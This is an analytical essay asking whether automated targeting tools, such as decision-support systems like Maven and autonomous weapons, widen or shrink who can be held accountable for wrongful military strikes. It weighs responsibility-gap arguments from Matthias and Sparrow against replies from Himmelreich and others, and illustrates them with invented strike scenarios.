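# Whether Automation Widens or Shrinks the Accountability Surface in Military Decision-Making

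## What the accountability surface is and how to measure it

Armed forces now use software for much of the work that comes before an attack, such as watching drone video, listing targets and matching weapons to them. When an attack wrongly kills people, the software may make it easier or harder to identify who should answer for it. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2024) introduced the term "accountability surface" for the degree to which others can hold the people involved in a military's use of force accountable for undue harm. Being accountable in this sense means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, such as a court martial or a disciplinary board. Scholars, lawyers and officers disagree about whether automation enlarges or shrinks the accountability surface.

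The debate about military AI began with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. But many of the tools now in use are decision-support systems, software that gives analysts or commanders information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them. Holland Michel calls both kinds automating technologies, meaning any tool that performs or shapes part of a human decision, whether or not it is part of a weapon. After a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, a Ukrainian drone developer said the attack had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

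The accountability surface extends beyond the person who fires, because that person acts on other people's decisions. Somebody sent the drone to a particular district because somebody else, relying on earlier intelligence, thought the district worth watching. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) draw on an analysis that counts 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, and they conclude that no single moral decision-maker exists. Software adds more steps early in this process. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects to the usual focus on a "human in the loop", the person who must authorise the release of force, because it draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data.

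### The chain that leads to a strike

The American military's published targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, the choice of weapon, the commander's decision, the attack, and an assessment of the results. The phases can overlap and repeat.

Early in the targeting process, analysts study pictures, intercepted calls and reports to judge whether a building or a person matters to the enemy. They have far more material than they can review. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, a satellite company's technology chief estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, does the first review,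 using computer-vision models to search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. An analyst still reviews the label but has less say in what gets looked at. Similarly, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that software that ranks targets influences which ones the user sees and concentrates on.

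In target development, staff turn a suspicion into a target. They open an electronic folder, record what the building does for the enemy, and choose the points to hit. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet a target that staff could easily have mistaken for something else. A validation board then compares the candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list names protected places such as schools and hospitals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specify that the agencies' replies clarify the risk of a strike and do not "reduce or share in" it, so formally the analysts advise and the commander carries the risk. This process was already partly automated in 2018, when web software compiled each folder from shared databases. Newer tools can nominate the target. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person because his daily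 movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

Other staff choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might harm, with the help of programs that calculate the best pairing of weapon and target. Meanwhile, a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war. The Joint Chiefs want one available at every level of command, and their appendix on automation describes no tool that replaces the lawyer's judgement. But the lawyer's advice depends on the facts in the folder, which software assembled. Blanchard and Bruun also mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition.

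At the approval stage, the commander accepts, rejects or changes a ranked list of targets. If expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. American doctrine forbids deciding such cases by a numerical process alone. Maven puts analysis and approval on one screen, where a user can pick a detected target, compare available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said the same work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

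During the strike phase, a crew or an operator confirms the target's identity and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Autonomous weapons belong only to this phase, whereas decision-support systems can appear almost anywhere in the cycle. After the strike, analysts assess the damage. Their approved reports go out in machine-readable form, and the databases behind the target folders update automatically. A mistake in assessing one strike can therefore become an input to the next.

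Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by a group that monitors civilian harm, follows one such chain in a fictional war. A phone enters a monitored area and sends a message. Software translates the message while the duty translator is away. The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency procedure. Another program gives the phone's owner a risk score of seven out of ten, which classes him as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, looks at part of it, and confirms the score. The story comes from critics of these systems and isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows how a doubtful translation can reach a commander as part of a finished intelligence report.

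Automation also changes how many people are in the chain. According to an assessment that CSIS cites, an American corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 needed about 20 people to match the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. But exercises are easier than war, and the comparison leaves out the engineers who built the software, the people who tested it and the officials who bought it, all of whom now have some part in what the 20 produce.

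### Holland Michel's metaphor

Holland Michel modeled the term "accountability surface" on "attack surface", which in cybersecurity means the extent to which hackers can get at a computer system. No computer system is simply safe or unsafe. He wanted a similar term for accountability because he thought people in the policy debate had treated whether a military system decides to kill on its own, and whether a human can answer for it, as yes-or-no questions when both are matters of degree.

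On autonomy, he imagines a drone that alerts its operators to objects of interest, after which people fly out and bomb them. Nobody would call that drone an autonomous weapon. If the drone also draws up the plan of attack and the human only approves or refuses it, the human still makes the formal decision, but much of the deciding has shifted to the drone. Real equipment can also shift between categories. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does so by itself.

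Accountability varies too. A military can punish the wrong person, or it can give a soldier a talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians. In both cases something happened, and in neither would most people say that accountability had worked. Holland Michel also keeps the amount of harm separate from the question of who answers for it. A tool that seldom kills the wrong people may still leave nobody answerable when it does. (Whether such tools reduce harm is itself in dispute: Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia had done so.)

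One awkward feature of the metaphor is that a small attack surface is good, because it gives a hacker fewer points to attack, while a small accountability surface is bad. The counterpart of the attack surface would be the set of places where nobody is held accountable. Holland Michel seems to mean this at one point, when he calls the surface "a measure of all the gaps where accountability is applied in practice". Taken literally, that would mean a military with more gaps has a larger surface. The rest of his brief, including the forecast that automation will probably shrink the surface, uses the opposite sense, which is the only one that fits his definition.

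His wording also switches between two things worth measuring. His definition concerns whether people *can* be held accountable, but he wants militaries to ask of each new tool whether anyone in the organisation *will* be. The answers may differ, since a country might have excellent laws and never use them. His question may also leave out people who are involved in a use of force but don't belong to the military organisation, such as a software engineer at a private contractor. Counting them makes a large difference to the result, as the example below shows.

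### Blame, liability and having to answer

Part of the disagreement about automation comes from treating several kinds of responsibility as one. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome, whether or not any institution acts on it. Legal liability means that the law penalizes what someone did or requires them to repair the damage. Accountability in practice requires an institution that calls the person to explain and can act on the answer. An analyst who ignores a doubt may deserve blame without having broken any law. A commander may break the law and never face an inquiry. An officer who doesn't deserve blame may still lose a career over an error that no one could have spotted.

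Automation does not by itself relieve people of their legal duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law of war binds the humans who use a system, not the system itself. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, distinguishes traceability, a technical record of how a system reached its output, from accountability, which assigns the consequences to a human being. A log can show that a program gave a building a high score at 4.12 a.m. without settling who must answer for the consequences or whether anyone did wrong.

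In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four ways computers obscure accountability: the problem of many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies her list to soldiers working with autonomous systems. The problem of many hands is that when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone answerable for it. Armies had this problem long before computers. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that armies have spent centuries developing ways to cope with it, most obviously the chain of command.

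To say whether a surface has grown, one has to go through the people in the chain and put the same five questions to each:

1. Did this person contribute to the harm?
2. Could they have known that something was wrong, and could they have acted on it?
3. Does a rule bind them, whether a criminal law, a military regulation or a term of their contract?
4. Can anyone show what they did and what they knew?
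5. Does a body with power over them act on it?

Moral blame depends mostly on contribution and on the chance to know and act. Legal liability also requires a rule, and accountability in practice requires all five conditions, so a person who fails any one of them is excluded. Automation causes the most obvious problems with knowledge. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that weather data can pass from machine to machine and reach a user who has no idea whether a forecaster ever looked at them. If the data are out of date and the attack goes wrong, the user contributed, but it is hard to say what the user should have noticed.

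### An invented strike, before and after automation

Suppose a commander approves an attack on a building that the target list describes as an ammunition store. The building has been a clinic for a year. Recent photographs show patients queueing at the door, and intercepted phone calls record people making appointments.

In the first version of the story, six people handle the case without software that interprets the evidence. The imagery analyst sees the queue and leaves it out of the report. The signals analyst files the calls and tells nobody. A target developer skips the check that regulations require for recent civilian use, and the commander approves the folder although the box for that check is empty. The lawyer reads a folder that contains no sign of a clinic. The pilot receives coordinates and finds the building covered by cloud.

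In the second version, software replaces the two analysts. It processes the photographs and the calls, and classifies the building as an ammunition store with 91 per cent confidence. The target developer sees the score but cannot see the evidence behind it, and has three minutes. The commander has signed an order waiving the check for recent civilian use, although the regulations still require it. Three new people contribute to the outcome. A data engineer at a contractor knew that the training pictures included hardly any clinics. A tester noticed the weakness, but nobody kept the test records. A purchasing officer broke the rules by buying the system before the tests were finished. That purchase is fully documented, but the board that investigates strikes has no power to investigate purchases.

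| Person | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | Answerable | Replaced by software |
| Signals analyst | Answerable | Replaced by software |
| Target developer | Answerable | Could not have known |
| Legal adviser | Could not have known | Could not have known |
| Commander | Answerable | Answerable |
| Pilot | Could not have known | Could not have known |
| Data engineer | Not in the chain | No rule applies |
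| Tester | Not in the chain | Nobody can show it |
| Purchasing officer | Not in the chain | No body acts |
| **Contributors** | **6** | **7** |
| **Answerable on all five questions** | **4** | **1** |

The chain has gained a contributor, but only one of the four people who would have been answerable still is. Holland Michel raises this possibility in objecting to a United Nations diagram that spreads points of human contact across a weapon's whole life. He argues that more such points may make the responsible person harder to find.

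The result depends on the assumption that laws and investigations stay the same when the work moves to other people. If the engineer had a duty to report known weaknesses, someone had to keep the test records, and the board could examine purchases, four of the seven people would be answerable, as many as before. If the software also showed the target developer the photographs behind the score, and the developer had time to look at them, five would be answerable and the surface would have grown. So the example can't settle whether automation shrinks accountability in real armies. That depends on how often the people using the tools can see errors, and on whether rules and inquiries cover the people who now do the work.

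A headcount leaves out where the answerable people stand in the chain and what happens to them. Before automation, three of the four were junior staff. Afterwards only the commander is left, which some will think an improvement, since the commander had the most power to stop the attack. The consequences also matter, because four written reprimands may amount to less accountability than one trial. Someone comparing two militaries would need to report the number of answerable people, their rank and place, and the severity of the consequences separately, because combining them requires a judgement about how many reprimands are equivalent to a conviction.

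The table's yes-or-no answers also don't show how quickly small losses add up. Suppose each contributor has the same chance of a "yes" on each of the four remaining questions, given a "yes" on the ones before. With six contributors and a chance of 0.8 each time, the expected number of answerable people is 6 × 0.8⁴, or about 2.5. With seven contributors and a chance of 0.7, it is 7 × 0.7⁴, or about 1.7. The expected number falls by about a third even though there is one more contributor and each "yes" is only slightly less likely. At 0.7, it would take eleven contributors to exceed the original figure.

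## The view that automation shrinks the surface

The case for shrinkage starts from the common idea that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. If automation takes foresight and control away from the people involved in a decision, fewer of them can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death. Two philosophers developed this argument for machines that act on their own, and Holland Michel later made a version of it for software that only gives advice.

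### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) began *The responsibility gap* with the ordinary way of deciding who is responsible for what a machine does. The maker specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the maker is responsible instead. For example, someone whose candle burns down the house can blame the candle factory only if the candle malfunctioned, for instance by exploding. Matthias thought this division fair because it assigns responsibility according to control. The operator knows from the instructions what to expect of the machine, and so can decide what to do with it.

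Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that photographs the ground it covers, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and picks its route by comparing new ground with its records. In his example, the rover drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, the code had no mistakes, and the rover was using information it collected after landing. Matthias wrote that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He called this a responsibility gap, a harm that it seems someone should answer for, though nobody fairly deserves the blame.

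Part of Matthias's argument is technical. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line and find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, and its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Some systems also keep learning in use by trial and error, so their makers have to accept mistakes along the way. Matthias argues that statistics don't solve the problem either. Even if 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best performance, there is no guarantee that a particular elevator will.

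People often want learning machines for places where they have no expert to check each result before anyone acts on it. A supervisor also can't usefully check a machine that has better information or works faster than any human. Matthias thought society had to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in service. If the makers stop the learning before delivery, they can at least test the version that soldiers will use.

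Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom a court should try if an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence deliberately bombed enemy soldiers who had laid down their weapons. In his example nothing malfunctions. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they are bad reasons. His argument has five premises:

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
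2. Nobody can fairly answer for what they could neither predict nor control.
3. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon can neither predict nor control its choices.
4. The commander who sends it into battle doesn't control its choices either.
5. The weapon itself can't answer, because nobody can punish it.

He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow argued that respect requires a person to be responsible for killing enemies. If no one accepts that responsibility, he wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He also held that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. He allowed for accidents, but objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

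Sparrow compared the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander was a harder case, because armies already hold that whoever orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thought this rule worked for the weapons of 2007 but wouldn't work for a weapon that chose its own targets, since the commander's orders would influence the choice without determining it. He argued that punishing the machine would require making it suffer, and that the suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine an apology if it turned out to be innocent. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed would be as serious as sending a soldier to die.

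Robert Sparrow's closest comparison for autonomous weapons is child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to be held responsible for what they do. An army could still hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but it would then sometimes punish officers for actions they couldn't control.

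### Which premises the critics attack

Simpson and Müller argue that respect for the people at risk requires a fair distribution of risk rather than someone to answer for every death. They think some malfunctions in a robot's use of lethal force could be permissible, depending on how reliable the robot has to be. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, answer a similar argument with the example of an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If that employee commits a wrong, their good record doesn't make it an accident.

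Other critics deny that blame requires control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check", which Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke regard as scapegoating. The latter two propose instead that a machine has no right to act freely because it can't respect the rights of others, so users who deploy one lend it their own right to act and take on the responsibility that comes with it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that blame requires control but denies that commanders lack it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, disputes the remaining premise, that nobody can punish a machine.

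A blank check would answer Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer, who has agreed to the terms. It would do less for accountability, because the officer could explain why the army used the machine but might not know why it picked a particular house. It could also let everyone else escape accountability. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), observed that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who may be responsible often ends there.

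### Errors that nobody could have seen

Sparrow noticed that part of his problem would remain even if a human made the final decision. He described a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other signals into moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but Sparrow asked if we can still hold the pilot responsible when the icon is wrong.

Holland Michel based his case for shrinkage on situations like this. Users can't detect every kind of machine error, and even when they know that a system has a bias, they may be unable to tell whether it matters to the decision in front of them. He argued that it would be unreasonable to blame them for failing to correct a mistake they couldn't have noticed. Blaming the builders and testers isn't entirely fair either, because if they had known about the problem and were acting in good faith, they would have addressed it.

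An analyst accepts a false detection, a planner relies on it to assign military value to a building, and other staff send aircraft. Holland Michel reasoned that if the analyst and the planner couldn't have spotted the mistake, neither could the person at the end of the chain. The deaths then result from what he called "blameless technical errors", citing an article in an American army journal. Such errors don't require advanced AI. He gave the example of drone crews who hit civilians because their cameras were too coarse to show that the people on screen weren't soldiers.

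Language models may make such errors harder to notice. According to Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, these models present wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones, so an untrained operator has trouble telling a sound recommendation from an invented one.

The claim about testers seems too quick. Testers acting in good faith can still be careless, and they may not have known about a flaw because they didn't look for it. Holland Michel's claim about the end of the chain holds only when the later people see nothing except what the earlier ones passed on. A pilot who can clearly see patients queueing outside a clinic has evidence that didn't come through the analyst's software.

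A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose three people review every proposed target, and each catches 70 per cent of the errors. If they work from separate evidence, the chance that all three miss an error is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so 27 out of 1,000 wrong targets get through. Now suppose all three read the same computer-generated record. The first reviewer catches the errors that leave some sign in the record and misses the other 30 per cent, where the record looks normal. In the worst case, the other two reviewers miss the same errors because they see the same record. Then 300 wrong targets get through with three approvals each, about eleven times as many as before.

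Most real arrangements would fall between these two cases. If, in a tenth of cases, the later reviewers can only repeat the first one's result, and all three are independent in the rest, the rate of missed errors is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 5.4 per cent. Shared evidence in a tenth of cases therefore roughly doubles the rate from the 2.7 per cent expected with full independence.

Whether the reviewers had separate evidence also affects how much blame each deserves. If they did, each had a real chance to catch the error and could have stopped the strike alone. An investigator can reasonably ask all three what they overlooked, though they may not be at fault, since a competent reviewer in this example still misses three errors in ten. If they shared a record that gave no sign of the error, they contributed to the deaths by approving the target, but they couldn't have known that anything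 was wrong, however carefully they read the record.

Someone else may still be to blame. Whoever designed the procedure promised three checks and provided closer to one. A reviewer who certifies an independent check without making one has also done wrong, whatever the record showed. Armies had shared errors before they had software, since a lawyer and a commander could always read the same folder with a mistake in it, but a single program can put the same kind of mistake into every folder it helps compile.

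### Many hands and Nissenbaum's barriers

Holland Michel's argument concerns people who couldn't have known. In large organisations, it can also be hard to identify the people who did know, or should have. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in a study of public officials. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, because several people in the organisation may deserve some of it.

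Thompson thought investigators gave up on individuals too easily. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argued against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one person, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible for something they all did. An analyst who accepted a machine's score can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that any colleague would have accepted it too.

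Thompson also advised describing the outcome narrowly. After an oil spill, an investigator may find no one responsible for the environmental damage but several people who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Similarly, it may be impossible to say who was responsible for all the deaths in a clinic but easy to say who waived the check for recent civilian use. Thompson admitted that this approach has limits, because the harm may still seem larger than everyone's shares of the blame combined. His remedy was to appoint additional people with the specific duty of finding and correcting faults in the organisation, so that others know whom to blame next time.

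Many hands also comes first on Nissenbaum's list of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the list and examines how it applies to machine learning. In 1996 she started from the premise that people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. Each barrier makes it harder to establish causation or fault, or to act on what has been established.

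When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a failure. In software, no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product, separate teams write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, the type of model and the measure of success. Developers often start with a large model that another company has trained, and many people contributed to that model too. If it fails on a specialized task, the fault may lie with the company for not saying what the model was suitable for, or with the developer for not asking.

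Nissenbaum's second barrier, the "bug", hides the fault because programmers have long treated some errors as a natural hazard of their work. In 1996 this could look like an excuse, but machine learning makes it more believable, since even a good model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection program that tests show to be 94 per cent accurate. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6 per cent.

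The same reasoning can apply to targets. Küsters and Conradie cite Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, who said that only about 90 per cent of the targets Israel's AI tools identified in Gaza were legitimate military targets. A developer might attribute any particular mistake to the expected 10 per cent error rate, but people know about an expected error rate in advance, and somebody decided that it was low enough.

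Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer for the harm. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the death but had no intent. Her remaining barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Software companies have used the terms customers accept on installation to disclaim responsibility for what their products do, so a company can own a program, profit from it and owe nothing when it fails. Matthias has also come to stress the power of companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

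Cooper and colleagues think these barriers come from how companies produce programs and how institutions adopt them, not from software itself. They also think engineers could trace a harm back through a model's components if someone required them to.

### Speed and volume

People may miss errors that they could have found with time to check carefully. Sparrow predicted that combat would eventually leave too little time for humans to make some decisions. He was thinking mainly of air combat and of weapons that fire on their own, but more recent critics apply his point to preparing target lists.

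Küsters and Conradie argue that the United States and Israel formally keep a human in charge, since an operator can approve or veto every target the software proposes. In practice, they say, the number of targets, the speed of the process and the incentives to keep going can leave the operator too little time to catch a mistake. They answer the claim that AI makes attacks more precise by arguing that precise identification of targets is worth little if nobody can check it. They rely largely on investigative journalism and legal analysis, so it is uncertain how often operators lack the time to check.

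A reviewer who works for eight hours and receives 100 targets has just under five minutes for each. With 500 targets, it is less than a minute. If an hour's work would have revealed that a building was a clinic, this reviewer had no real chance of detecting the error, even though it was detectable in principle. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) similarly argues that operators who can't critically examine what a system gives them aren't well enough informed to be responsible, even if they have a formal place in the process.

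A shortage of time excuses the reviewer but not whoever set the quota, unless the enemy forced the pace. An incoming missile may leave only seconds for a decision, but a list of buildings to attack over the next month usually allows more time. A commander who wants 500 targets a day can assign more reviewers or accept fewer targets. Küsters and Conradie likewise put most of the blame on the institutions around the software, and think better system design could often manage the technical problems.

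### Whether choosing an unpredictable tool removes the excuse

Much of the case for shrinkage depends on ignorance as an excuse, but a commander may choose a tool knowing that it makes mistakes. Thompson held that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's exact blunder to be responsible for it, as long as the executive should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. Devitt makes a similar exception for people who prevented themselves from being properly informed.

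Sparrow conceded part of this. If a weapon's makers have disclosed that it may attack the wrong targets, he wrote, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the commander of an autonomous weapon isn't responsible for what it does. He answered that full autonomy involves more than unpredictability, because the weapon makes its own choice. But that argument doesn't excuse someone who relies on software to label buildings or rank suspects. Such software can be unpredictable without making choices in Sparrow's sense, so its user is closer to an officer who orders artillery fire.

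Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that knowing something might go wrong doesn't by itself make a person responsible when it does. Someone who goes on holiday knows that a mugging or a plane crash is possible, but isn't to blame for either if they took reasonable precautions. But the traveller is the one who gets hurt, whereas a commander who uses an unreliable tool endangers other people who haven't agreed to the risk. Still, the objection has some force, because every weapon can go wrong, and a rule that made commanders answer for every conceivable mishap would blame them even for real accidents.

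Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, draws on the legal scholar Neha Jain to discuss where the threshold for a commander's liability might lie. A reckless person recognises a substantial risk and ignores it. But a risk that civilians would find shocking may seem normal to officers, and it is unclear whether a commander must have recognised a danger to particular people or only to civilians in general. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. Danaher points out that a reasonable commander always foresees some risk from an autonomous weapon, and if that were enough for liability, armies might avoid the technology even where it had real benefits. Whether a court could convict such a commander of a war crime also depends on the state of mind the crime requires.

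Morally, it helps to separate the decision to run a risk from the particular deaths that follow. Suppose tests show that a program mislabels one building in 20, and a commander approves 200 of its targets without further checks. If the program does as well in the field as in the tests, about ten of those targets will be wrong. Not knowing which ten is a poor excuse for a commander who knew roughly how many there would be and could have ordered more checks.

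Another commander uses the program only in the kind of area where engineers tested it, orders a second check from separate evidence, and still hits a clinic because of a flaw that nobody had reason to suspect. This commander has a good excuse, and the case fits Holland Michel's description of a blameless error. A third commander uses the program in a city unlike anything in the tests, knowing that nobody can say how many errors to expect there. By Thompson's standard, going ahead without extra precautions looks negligent.

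Ignorance is a better excuse for people who had no say in which program was used or how. An analyst who must use the program and a pilot who receives only coordinates may have had no way to check the target and no authority to demand a better tool. The excuse is weaker for the officers who selected the program, decided where to use it and set the pace of the reviews. The argument that automation shrinks accountability is therefore more convincing for junior staff than for their superiors, at least for moral blame.

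The excuse also gets weaker with time. Küsters and Conradie note that researchers had described how opaque these systems were, and how people tended to trust them too much, years before armies used them in Gaza and Iran, so a senior officer can hardly claim to have known nothing about either problem. A specific flaw may still come as a surprise, but once an investigation has traced a wrongful strike to it and someone has passed the finding on, the next commander who uses the same version has been warned about it.

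## The view that automation widens the surface

Somebody chose the program, set it up and decided where to use it, even if the analyst who had to trust it and the pilot who received only coordinates have good excuses. People who think automation widens the accountability surface start from choices like these. They argue that automation adds people who have to make morally serious decisions, and that anyone who chooses to use an unpredictable system is responsible for the risk. They also argue that governments can write rules that give people new duties, so that more of them have to answer when something goes wrong.

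### The sunrise diagram

Diplomats in Geneva discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2018 the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, who chaired the treaty's expert group on the subject, presented delegates with a diagram known as the "sunrise slide". It showed the points of contact between people and a weapon over the weapon's whole life. The group's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists six: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment (with training and command), use (including the power to abort), and assessment afterwards.

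One weapon that the delegates discussed, an anti-tank artillery shell that had been in service for fifteen years, shows why the earlier stages matter. The crew selects a target area, and the shell releases two munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. Each munition attacks a target if it finds one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can stop the munitions after their release, and no human makes a decision at the moment of attack. But engineers decided which heat and radar readings should count as a target, lawyers in two countries approved the weapon, and the crew picked the area. If a munition hit a bus, an investigator could question all of them.

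The argument may apply even better to decision-support software. An analyst who studies a photograph has some idea of how sure they need to be, but probably couldn't put a number on it afterwards, whereas a program needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a program scores 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. With a strict threshold, it lists 80 of the military buildings and 9 of the 900 civilian ones. With a looser threshold, it lists 95 military buildings and 45 civilian ones. Loosening the threshold adds 15 real targets and 36 civilian buildings to the list. Whoever does so is deciding how much danger civilians should face, a decision that perhaps nobody made openly before automation. An investigator can ask who set the threshold and what test results they had seen.

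Automation also creates jobs in which people can make fatal mistakes. Delegates heard about an underwater vessel, then in development, that would compare sonar readings with a registry of ships and hold back or divert its torpedoes if the ship was civilian. Somebody has to keep that registry up to date. If that person leaves out a ferry and the vessel sinks it, they have contributed to the deaths, much as a lookout would have by mistaking the ferry for a warship.

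Some delegations argued that spreading human control over many stages doesn't dilute responsibility, because accountability connects them all. Holland Michel thinks the extra stages may obscure who is responsible, and adds that the diagram follows a single weapon, whereas an attack often depends on several automated tools. If an attack used three tools with six stages each, an investigator would have 18 stages to examine, some of them inside private companies.

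His objection is that the responsible people are hard to find, and it leaves open whether they did anything wrong. The diagram identifies people who may have contributed to a death, but it doesn't establish what they could have known, which rules bound them, or whether anyone could prove what they did. The experts themselves wrote that states should keep working on "clarifying the accountability threads", so the connections between the stages were still unclear. More stages would help an investigation if each had a named person in charge and a record of that person's decisions. Without names and records, people at each stage can shift blame to the other 17.

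### What a commander controls

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon doesn't choose its individual targets, and Matthias and Sparrow took this lack of control as a reason not to blame the commander. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and asks what the commander controls. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome wouldn't happen in any of them without that order.

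Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. The commander controlled that outcome. The case is harder if the order is to patrol a large region, out of contact, and attack any legitimate target. The weapon bombs a truck. In a similar situation it might have bombed a different truck, or nothing, so the commander didn't control whether this truck was hit. But the order created a chance that some targets would be bombed, which wouldn't have existed without it. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that the commander controls it, in the sense of controlling whether people face the risk.

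Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer can't control which victim dies, but is plainly responsible. Because a killer has bad intentions and a commander may have good ones, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the leader of a mountain rescue orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. The leader may deserve no blame but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

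Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for the bombing itself, not only for a risk. Himmelreich points out that this conflicts with two other claims, that the commander had no control over the bombing and that responsibility requires control. Some philosophers define control more loosely, so that the commander does control the bombing. Others deny that responsibility requires control over the outcome. They may trace responsibility back to an earlier decision, as most people do with a drunk driver who could no longer steer properly but chose to drink. Himmelreich himself gives up the claim that the commander is responsible for that particular bombing. All these positions leave the commander responsible for something, so a defender of the responsibility gap has to argue against each of them.

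Himmelreich also doubts that ignorance would excuse the commander. Everyone knows that soldiers and machines sometimes mistake civilians for fighters, and armies normally test a weapon and tell commanders how often it fails. He thinks people who make dangerous decisions on behalf of others have to meet a higher standard of foresight.

The weakness of Himmelreich's argument is that a probabilistic outcome, in which the weapon is deployed and then either bombs something or doesn't, is hardly more than the deployment itself. A minister who decides whether to buy the weapon could control a risk in much the same sense. That supports the case for a wider surface, but it doesn't help an investigator decide how much the minister and the commander each have to answer for. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be before it no longer counts, and when a commander deserves blame as well as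 having to explain. He also limits the argument to commanders who had a real choice about using the weapon, so it gives no reason to hold an analyst responsible for a program that superiors imposed.

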